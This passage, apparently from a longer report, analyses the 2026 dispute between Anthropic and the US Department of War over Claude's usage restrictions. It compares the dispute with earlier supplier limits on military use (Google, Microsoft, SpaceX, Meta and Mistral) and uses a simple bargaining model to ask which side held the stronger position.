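Neither ruling cancels the other. Lin's court is in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, so D.C. Circuit decisions do not bind her. Her judgment does not bind the D.C. Circuit either, which is the only court that can review exclusions under Section 4713.

This also explains why the Department could keep removing Claude after the first ruling in California went against it. In March, Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred agencies from carrying out the two directives and the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 exclusion stayed in force. The injunction is probably why the Department reissued its removal order a week later in milder language.

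### What may a contractor do now?

As of late November 2026, what a government can do to a developer that refuses depends on the type of work. For example, an engineering firm might design parts for the Navy, analyse data for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and make pumps for private customers.

A contractor working for the Navy may not use Claude on that work without an exemption from the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the restrictions apply to contractors' work for the Pentagon as well as to the military itself.

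The firm may use Claude to design pumps for private customers. Hegseth's directive would have forbidden this, but Lin set it aside and the government doesn't defend it. The firm needs to keep this work separate from its Navy contract, though. If its engineers used Claude to write a program for the pump business and then reused it on the Navy contract, they could run into trouble. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

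The FDA contract is less certain. The Section 4713 exclusion covers the Department of War, and Trump's directive no longer gives agencies a lawful basis for a ban. The firm may therefore use Claude if its contract allows, but the FDA may still prefer another model. Before the March injunction, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for an FDA contract. Any civilian agency head could also start a separate exclusion under Section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute would make the exclusion easier to defend.

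### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. A majority of those judges must vote to rehear a case, which happens at most a few times a year.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case. Writing on 20 November, he cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases are modest evidence for his prediction, because three well-known reversals can't show how often the court leaves such rulings alone. The dissent and the breadth of the majority's reading may be better reasons to expect a rehearing.

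Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, Claude will remain excluded from the Department unless the Department withdraws the exclusion or a court suspends it or sets it aside. The panel delayed the effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown, but this made little practical difference because the exclusion had been in force since March. If the full court declines to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

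In the California case, the government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against the final judgment in August, which it normally has 60 days to do. Lin refused even a seven-day delay of her permanent injunction, because the government had complied with the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

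## What happened when other suppliers tried to limit a state's use?

Anthropic was not the first company to object to what a state did with its technology. Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and Meta have all tried to limit a military's use of a product, and at least two suppliers have reportedly promised Israel not to limit its use. The cases can be compared by what each supplier controlled, how it learned of the use, what it did, and how the customer responded. Some cases involve cloud storage or satellite links, whose suppliers face much the same problem as AI developers.

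### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to use software to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google joined later that year through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had used the contractor to conceal its role, and that Google expected the contract, which it described as worth $9 million, to grow to $250 million a year.

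Google's managers knew what the software was for, but most of its staff did not. When the press revealed the contract in March 2018, several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition against it. On 1 June Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

By then Google had little control over the software it had delivered. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the company left. Another firm maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and stopped its Maven work. Google had also helped with the handover. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a senior Google executive told staff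 that the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computers.

The Pentagon easily found other suppliers. Anduril, a defence start-up, had won a Maven contract in 2018, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Contract records described by Data Center Dynamics show about $30 million of related work for Microsoft from 2019 and $20 million for Amazon from 2020. AI News (2019) relayed a report that Palantir had also taken up the project. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, which later ran Claude.

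Google's departure may have slowed Project Maven. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who blamed such a delay for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and who thought better software would have saved them. But he was defending his own project, and Maven's early software was wrong more than half the time, so his claim is hard to accept without more evidence.

The protest had a clearer effect on Google, which was wary of defence work for several years. But Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to about a thousand. Google told its staff that it "proudly"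 works with the military.

The reported terms give Google very little leverage. Under them, its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that if Google's safeguards blocked a lawful use, the company would have to remove them. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, wrote publicly that Google "can't veto usage". Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

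### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft was in a stronger position than Google because it ran the computers. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Guardian report *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reprinted in the Irish Examiner, describes a system that collected millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank.

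Microsoft did not know what was in the files it was storing. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited this type of use, but it had also promised customers not to look at their content. A review published in May 2025 had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August, and Microsoft announced a second review nine days later.

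Investigators in the second review did not open the recordings either. They went through Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, thanked the newspaper, whose sources "had information we could not access". Microsoft could have looked at its customer's data, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov, but had chosen not to.

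On 25 September, seven weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. It gave the ministry a chance to show that the use had complied with Microsoft's terms. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said the company still supplied the ministry with other services, including software, cloud services and AI translation. Microsoft had limited one use without losing the customer, which Anthropic failed to do.

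But Unit 8200 had plenty of warning. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this, according to CBS News. In its own account, Microsoft only cites public reports of a move to "a competing cloud platform".

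The cut-off may still have left Israeli authorities without some files. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes an October 2026 dispute in a US criminal case over recordings of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. A representative of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reportedly told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the original files since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. The site is a small outlet summarising court filings, and it also mentions reports that Unit 8200 had made extra backups. Perhaps the unit copied most of the archive but not all of it.

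The episode also led to changes inside Microsoft. The head of its Israeli office left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and Microsoft put the office under its French management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft says it is tightening its checks before signing national security contracts and reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. An employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters. The Decoder (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that investigators examined whether Israeli staff felt torn between Microsoft and the military.

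Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, sees the case as a sign that large technology companies are increasingly able to limit state surveillance. Microsoft stopped Unit 8200 from using part of Azure, but there is no sign that the unit stopped collecting calls.

### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, republished by The Wire, reports that the contract prohibits both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. The investigation is based on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract.

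If the documents are genuine, Google and Amazon have the same technical power to disable an account that Microsoft had, but would breach their contracts by using it. Israel had evidently considered that a supplier might withdraw service, as Microsoft did four years later.

Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and Google has said that its usual terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. But a contract could include a usage policy and still take away the supplier's right to enforce it. Neither company is known to have tried to restrict an Israeli use under Nimbus, so outsiders can't tell how the clause would work in practice.

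The contract also shows how a state can choose suppliers by their terms. Sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and that its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. According to GeekWeek's Polish report *Microsoft zwolnił szefa w Izraelu. Chmura Azure inwigilowała Palestyńczyków*, the Israeli army now uses Google's and Amazon's services under Nimbus without hindrance.

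### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has more control over its product than any of these companies. Its Starlink satellites provide internet access through small dishes, and the company decides where the service works. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022.

The best-known refusal came that September, when Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, said that Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off. He said he had refused an emergency request to turn it on because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected his account.

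In July 2025, Reuters made the more serious allegation that Musk had also ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. It cited three people familiar with the order. At least a hundred dishes reportedly lost service, and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

SpaceX publicly confirmed a broader limit in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control attack drones. She said it had never meant people to use the service as a weapon.

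SpaceX seems to have learned of these uses more easily than Microsoft did. Ukraine had to ask for coverage near Crimea, and the network needs a dish's approximate location to serve it. A company in this position can stop an operation within minutes, and officials feared Anthropic had the same power over Claude.

Ukraine stayed with Starlink anyway because it had nothing comparable. In April 2025 the European operator Eutelsat said it had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine, while Starlink had about 50,000. The United States tried to reduce the risk by contract. The New York Times reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon was buying 400 to 500 new Starlink terminals for Ukraine under a deal that let the Pentagon, rather than the supplier, decide where they would work.

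Russian forces also used Starlink, with terminals obtained through middlemen. Ukraine complained publicly in early 2024, but SpaceX could not switch off every terminal near the front without also disconnecting Ukrainian users. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals and blocked the rest. Ukrainian officials said that Russian units lost their connections, and Musk wrote that the measures appeared to have worked.

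### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta could do nothing similar when Chinese military researchers used one of its models without permission. The company had released the weights of its Llama models for download, under terms that prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, including some from the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. They had tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it to help with intelligence and operational decisions.

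Meta had no record of what the researchers did with their copy, and the use became known because they published it. The company said any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. It added that a single outdated model hardly mattered, given how much China was spending on AI. Meta could not recall the copy and had little prospect of enforcing a licence against a foreign army.

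The paper is weak evidence of military benefit. The base model was already old, Reuters found no confirmation that anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and the researchers did not explain how they had measured its performance. But the paper shows that a written ban did not stop military researchers from using the weights.

Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use of Llama for US agencies working on defence and national security, and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added several other allies, including France, Germany and Japan, as well as NATO and European Union institutions. The ban had constrained American contractors, which had lawyers and reputations to protect, more than the Chinese military, so Meta mostly removed a restriction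 on the users who were likely to obey it.

Chinese researchers also need Llama less than they did in 2024. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military suppliers and researchers were working with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### France chooses Mistral

A state can avoid a foreign supplier's terms by buying from a domestic one. In January 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains its own models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, which are to run on French-controlled infrastructure.

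The ministry presented the agreement as a matter of sovereignty, meaning control over its data and technology. It did not say that an American company had refused a French military use, and it announced the agreement weeks before the US ban on Anthropic. The agreement is good evidence that France wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers, but only indirect evidence that it was worried about their usage policies.

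If Mistral objected to a military use, France would be dealing with a company subject to French law and would already have the models on machines it controlled. France would still depend on foreign suppliers for other things, such as the American chips Mistral trains its models on. It might also have to accept a weaker model than the best American one. A smaller country without a company like Mistral could get some of the same protection by running open-weight models on its own computers.

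### Hosting or written terms?

The table compares the cases in which a supplier tried to limit a use, together with Nimbus, where the contract reportedly forbids it.

| Case | Who ran the system? | Written limit | Did the use of that product stop? | What the supplier confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | Evidently the military and other contractors | None known at first | Not when Google left | Its exit and the handover |
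| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Microsoft | Banned mass surveillance | Yes, for the disabled services | The cut-off, but not where the data went |
| Google and Amazon, Nimbus | Google and Amazon | Reportedly overridden by the contract | No known attempt | That their usual terms apply (Google) |
| Starlink, Crimea | SpaceX | Not meant for weapons | Yes, for that attack | Musk's refusal |
| Starlink, Russian forces | SpaceX | No service for Russia | Largely, after about two years | That it blocked unauthorised use |
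| Meta, Llama | Anyone with a copy | Banned military use | No | That the use was unauthorised |

Control of hosting seems to predict success better than the wording of the ban. Meta's terms were as clear as Microsoft's, but only Microsoft could disable anything. Meta and SpaceX are an even closer comparison, because in both cases a foreign military got hold of a product against the supplier's rules. Unlike Meta, which could only object, SpaceX could eventually block the dishes.

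Contracts can still take away a host's freedom to act. Nimbus reportedly does this outright, and the Pentagon's Starlink deal moved one important control to the customer. Google's 2026 agreement reportedly goes further and would require the company to adjust its own safeguards on request. A supplier that hosts its model but has signed such a clause may have little more leverage than one that has handed over the weights.

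Stopping the use of one product is also a modest success. Maven continued after Google left, and Unit 8200 probably still has most of its recordings. One Ukrainian attack, however, failed because no other network could support it. Moving stored files to another cloud is fairly easy, but an army can't quickly replace thousands of satellites. How easily a state can replace a product may explain these outcomes as well as who hosts it does.

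Six cases can suggest a pattern but not prove one, especially since journalists and leakers largely determined which cases became public. If a company quietly talked an agency out of some use, or quietly gave in, the public would probably not hear about it. The cases also differ in too many ways at once. Microsoft, for example, was dealing with a long-standing customer that wanted to keep its other services, while Meta was dealing with researchers who had never been its customers.

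## Which side has the stronger bargaining position?

When a state dislikes a supplier's limits, either the state accepts them, the supplier drops them, or the state goes without the product and the supplier loses the customer. In February 2026 neither the Department of War nor Anthropic backed down, so they parted. A small bargaining model, with one inequality for each side, helps explain why.

### One inequality for each side

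If the state accepts a restriction, it gives up whatever the restriction forbids. If it leaves, it works with a weaker system until a substitute catches up, and it also pays for the change. It should accept the restriction if

*R* < *g* × *m* + *k*

If the developer lifts the restriction, it may lose staff and customers and act against its own principles. If it holds out, it loses the contract and may face punishment. It should give way if

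*C* < *V* + *p* × *D*

The values in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | What the restriction costs the state | $60 million |
| *g* | Average monthly loss from using the next-best system | $10 million |
| *m* | Months until a substitute catches up | 6 |
| *k* | Switching cost | $40 million |
| *C* | What lifting the restriction costs the developer | $500 million |
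| *V* | Value of the lost contract to the developer | $150 million |
| *p* | Probability of a sanction | 0.3 |
| *D* | Damage from a sanction | $2 billion |

Leaving would cost this state 10 × 6 + 40 = $100 million, more than the $60 million cost of the restriction, so it should accept. Holding out would cost the developer 150 + 0.3 × 2,000 = $750 million, more than the $500 million cost of giving way, so it should give way too.

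Both sides would therefore rather concede than end the relationship, and the one that looks less likely to concede will probably win. A public deadline helps the state because backing down afterwards would be embarrassing, and a published refusal helps the developer for the same reason. If both sides commit publicly, the relationship may end even though neither wanted it to.

| | Developer would give way | Developer would hold out |
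|---|---|---|
| **State would accept** | Either side may win, or both may miscalculate | The restriction stays |
| **State would refuse** | The restriction goes | The two sides part |

The developer's decision depends mostly on the risk of a sanction. Without that risk, holding out would cost only the $150 million contract, and the developer would keep its restriction. With it, the developer should give way if it thinks the probability of a sanction is above 17.5 per cent, the point at which the expected cost of holding out equals the $500 million cost of giving way (150 + 0.175 × 2,000 = 500).

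The example also assumes that the state loses the old model immediately, but President Trump's order gave the Department six months to phase out Claude. If the state could keep the old model for the first four of the six months a substitute needs to catch up, leaving would cost it 10 × 2 + 40 = $60 million, the same as the restriction. A developer that can't switch off copies it has already delivered therefore has a weaker bargaining position than the capability gap suggests.

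### What Anthropic could lose

Anthropic's direct agreement with the Department was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $14 billion. The agreement was at most about 0.7 per cent of that, so Anthropic could easily afford to lose it.

But Anthropic also earned money from contractors that used Claude. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated the possible losses in a court declaration reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. If customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Department, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk. If many of them decided that they could lose government work by dealing with Anthropic at all, the loss could reach "multiple billions". A loss of $2 billion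 would have been about 14 per cent of the February run rate.

Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had earned just over $5 billion since it began selling its products, but it had raised more than $60 billion in outside capital. He described a loop in which investors avoid a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid one that is struggling to raise money. Without new capital, Anthropic could not train its next models. One major investor told him that the Department had contacted several of its portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

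Some of Anthropic's backers were exposed to government pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions in Anthropic and also supplied the military. If Secretary Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company had held, it would have threatened Anthropic's funding as well as its sales.

Rao had reason to emphasise the worst case, because Anthropic was asking the court for urgent protection. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites insiders who put the long-term loss from a lasting blacklisting at tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't explain how they reached that figure.

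Anthropic's revenue kept growing. The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* reports that the run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $19 billion by early March. The last $5 billion of the increase came in a few weeks. That amount was fifty times the most the Department could have paid Anthropic in a year. Most of this growth must have come before the ban could have had much effect, so later figures are more informative. In early April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that more than 1,000 business customers were spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic, up from 500 at the end of February.

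The sanctions may still have hurt Anthropic, which might have grown even faster without them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the broadest measures after a month. By then, Anthropic told the court, over a hundred business customers had contacted the company expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". But the collapse that Rao feared had not happened by April, and Anthropic was able to sell shares to the public in November.

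### What the Department could lose

Nobody has published a dollar estimate of what the Department lost by giving up Claude. In March, insiders told Axios that Claude was "vastly better" for warfare than any other model on the market, and that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close. Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that defence staff favoured Claude Gov because it was easy to use.

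Hegseth seems to have agreed that the gap was large. At the 24 February meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. In the bargaining model's terms, he accepted that *g* was high and bet that *m* was low. The bet was reasonable, since the Department was running ChatGPT and Grok in Maven by September, but the changeover was harder than his remark suggested.

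The restrictions, by contrast, seem to have disrupted the Department's work very little. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that, according to Anthropic, its two limits had never affected a government mission. The Department said mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Officials planning for a future war might still have seen a limit that had not yet affected them as a serious problem, especially the one on autonomous weapons. But for the missions up to that point, accepting the restrictions would have been less disruptive than replacing Claude.

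On these figures, the Department had the stronger position, mainly because it could punish Anthropic and Anthropic had no comparable threat. The Department's loss would also shrink as other models improved. Yet Anthropic had enough commercial revenue to refuse anyway. A start-up that earned most of its money from the Department would probably have had to give in even without the threat of a sanction.

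### The price of setting a precedent

The Department may have refused because other suppliers would ask for whatever it gave Anthropic. Suppose the state in the worked example has four other suppliers, and each has an even chance of winning a limit that costs the state another $60 million. The expected cost of granting the first exception rises to 60 + 4 × 0.5 × 60 = $180 million. Leaving the first supplier still costs $100 million, so the state should refuse an exception that it would have granted if no other supplier would ask for one.

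Some evidence suggests that officials thought this way. Under Secretary Michael wanted the same terms for every supplier. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that Amodei's public refusal infuriated defence officials, who believed he was partly addressing AI engineers at rival companies. They feared this could "poison the well" for later dealings with the industry.

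Punishing a supplier can also be worthwhile for the government, even when it hurts the government too, because it sets a precedent. The Department could have quietly stopped buying Claude, but a public sanction showed other suppliers what might happen if they refused. Before the deadline passed, experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the outcome might show other leading firms that working with the Pentagon meant losing control of their inventions.

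The two court rulings have changed that threat. The California judgment removed the ban on all dealings with military contractors, so the next company to refuse should face something closer to Rao's narrow estimate. But the D.C. Circuit's decision made a sanction covering military work more credible. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

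The Department's agreement to new surveillance wording for OpenAI within three days of the break is harder to explain. OpenAI had asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* (2026). The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had first accepted "all lawful purposes", so the Department could then add limits without conceding that a supplier may forbid a lawful use. If so, the Department cared more about the principle of who decides than about the wording of particular limits. Axios doubted that OpenAI's exact language would be enough to settle the dispute with Anthropic.

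Harsh treatment of one supplier could also drive others away. According to Thubron, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that using emergency supply chain powers in a purchasing dispute could make it harder for the government to get the best tools. The council also joined TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) at the D.C. Circuit. But by the time that brief reached the court, several large technology companies were about to sign new agreements with the Department.

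The risk of setting a precedent gave Anthropic another reason not to give way. If it had dropped its limits for the Department, other agencies and allied governments could have asked for the same.

### OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers

The Department had begun arranging alternatives to Anthropic before it gave the company a deadline. In mid-February, an official told Axios that one of three rival developers had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" in classified and unclassified work. The other two were showing more flexibility than Anthropic, according to *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026). The official had a reason to make Anthropic feel replaceable, but later events supported the claim.

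OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order on 27 February. Chief executive Sam Altman said the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026). OpenAI published its amendments on 2 March, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites reports from the next day that the parties had not yet formally signed them.

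The other agreements took about two months. The press reported Google's agreement in the last week of April, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). On 1 May, nine weeks after the break, the Department announced agreements to use AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. The Department added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports.

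Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI offered the closest substitutes for Claude. Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the computers that models run on, and NVIDIA mainly supplies chips. But the Department needed only one good substitute, and having three gave it some protection if another supplier refused.

Outsiders know little about what the eight companies conceded. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren complains that the Department released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails. Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, but little of the contracts' wording has in fact become public. Some of the companies may have obtained limits that nobody has reported.

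If one developer refuses, the state can give the contract to another developer that accepts the terms and has a model that is good enough for the job and can get security approval soon. The state can then go ahead with the use, and the first developer no longer has any say in it. This is likely for summarising reports, where several models do nearly as well. A developer with a clear lead in a harder task, such as long cyber operations, can expect its refusal to delay the use by some months.

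A developer's refusal can still affect the terms a competitor agrees to. Critics compared OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's demands, and Altman soon announced stricter terms, as The Intercept reported. If Anthropic had left quietly, critics would have had less to compare. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have made its terms stricter anyway.

### Could the developers refuse together?

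OpenAI said that other frontier developers generally shared its opposition to mass domestic surveillance and to directing autonomous weapons, so a joint refusal was at least imaginable.

In the worked example, a joint refusal would leave the state with only open-weight models. Suppose this tripled the monthly loss to $30 million, and no adequate substitute appeared for a year. Leaving would then cost 30 × 12 + 40 = $400 million, well above the $180 million cost of granting exceptions, so the state should accept the restriction. If a single frontier developer agreed to allow the use, the cost of leaving would fall back to $100 million, the other developers would lose their contracts, and the use would go ahead.

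Every developer would therefore be tempted to drop the restriction first, even if all of them preferred to keep it. A joint refusal is more likely to last if there are few suppliers, if each can see what the others have signed, and if staff or customers punish a company that gives in. Secret contract terms make it hard to tell whether a company has given in. Trust was also poor in 2026, when Amodei's leaked memorandum called much of what OpenAI and the Department were saying about their deal "just straight up lies".

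An explicit pact could also be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to sell. The closest precedent is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Private lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to defend poor people, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within weeks. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal, even though the buyer was a government and the lawyers argued that better pay would mean better defence.

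AI developers could reply that they wanted a safety limit, not more money. That might help them, but courts have been wary of such arguments. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court refused to treat safety as a justification for restricting competition. A written agreement to withhold models from the Department would be especially risky because the Department is part of the same government that enforces antitrust law.

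Each developer may still decide independently to refuse, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. Developers may also jointly ask Congress to ban a use, because competition law generally protects joint lobbying. A statute would bind every American supplier, so none could gain an advantage by selling what the others refused to sell. Lobbying is therefore safer than a boycott and potentially more effective.

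### Pressure from staff and customers

Amodei had to consider his own engineers as well as the Department. Before the break, Axios reported that some of them were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. Defence officials believed his public statement was partly meant for employees upset about Claude's use in the Venezuela operation. Skilled researchers can easily find other jobs, so Anthropic might have lost people it could not quickly replace if it had given way.

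Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side against the sanctions. Townhall, a conservative outlet, reports that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter during the dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of the two companies, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit on 13 March. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology and its potential for catastrophic misuse.

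These employees took some risk by opposing an important customer of their employers. But objecting to the punishment of a competitor is easier than stopping one's own company from selling to the military. OpenAI kept its military agreement with some changes, and Google signed one despite a separate protest by hundreds of its staff. There seem to be no published figures on whether any of this affected resignations or recruitment.

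Ordinary customers also reacted, at least briefly. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 per cent from one day to the next. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, and Anthropic launched a tool for importing saved information from other chatbots.

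Nearly four times as many people removed ChatGPT as on the previous day, but the increase doesn't show how many users OpenAI lost. If 1 user in 1,000 normally removes the app on a given day, about 4 in 1,000 did so that day. The backlash may still have mattered, because OpenAI changed its terms within days. The backlash also gave Anthropic another reason to hold out, since giving way would have disappointed people who had just switched to Claude.

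Business customers had more at stake. Thubron reports that Microsoft said it would keep using Anthropic's technology in products outside defence work. That decision limited the damage from the sanctions, because other companies could see that a large military supplier did not feel obliged to cut all ties with Anthropic.

### Politics and reputation

Federal officials disagreed over Claude, although the bargaining model treats the state as a single buyer that compares costs. Some privately wanted it for warfare and cyber defence, while Hegseth insisted on "all lawful uses" or nothing. In September, Michael publicly repeated that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke about the company, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

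Anthropic and the Trump administration were also at odds politically before the contract dispute. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Amodei was one of the few leading technology executives who had neither donated heavily to Trump nor praised him in public. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue".

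Axios suggested that Anthropic might settle the dispute by donating to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme unrelated to military use that gives $1,000 to each newborn whose parents enrol. Brad Gerstner, an investor in Anthropic who helped design the scheme, could have acted as a go-between. A donation would not have made autonomous weapons safer or Claude easier to replace, so if it could have ended the dispute, the burden of the restrictions was not the main obstacle.

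Reputation is also hard to measure. Anthropic presents itself as a company that puts safety first, so dropping the two limits under threat would have made its other promises less believable. Hegseth had called his decision "final", and reversing it would have weakened his next ultimatum. One could add these losses to *C* and *R*, but only by guessing their size, and large enough guesses would make the inequalities fit any outcome.

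They fit the last days of the talks especially poorly. People at Anthropic and advisers to Amodei thought the two sides had come "within inches" of a deal, and Michael's email of 4 March suggests that he agreed. If they were that close, either side could have conceded the remaining points without giving up much. By then Trump and other officials had publicly berated the company. A person familiar with the talks partly blamed those attacks for the failure to reach a deal. Amodei later apologised for the tone of his leaked memorandum. Almost everyone else involved in the talks told Axios that, without Hegseth and Amodei, Claude would have been the US military's default AI.

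## Should a private developer be able to restrict lawful government use?

Both sides in the Anthropic dispute accept that a developer may refuse to sell to the military and that the military may buy from someone else. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei called the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative". Thayer, whose think tank supported the government in court, wrote that a company may criticise the government "and decline its business". The two sides disagree about whether a developer that sells its model to the government may forbid some lawful uses of it.

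### Who answers for the use of force?

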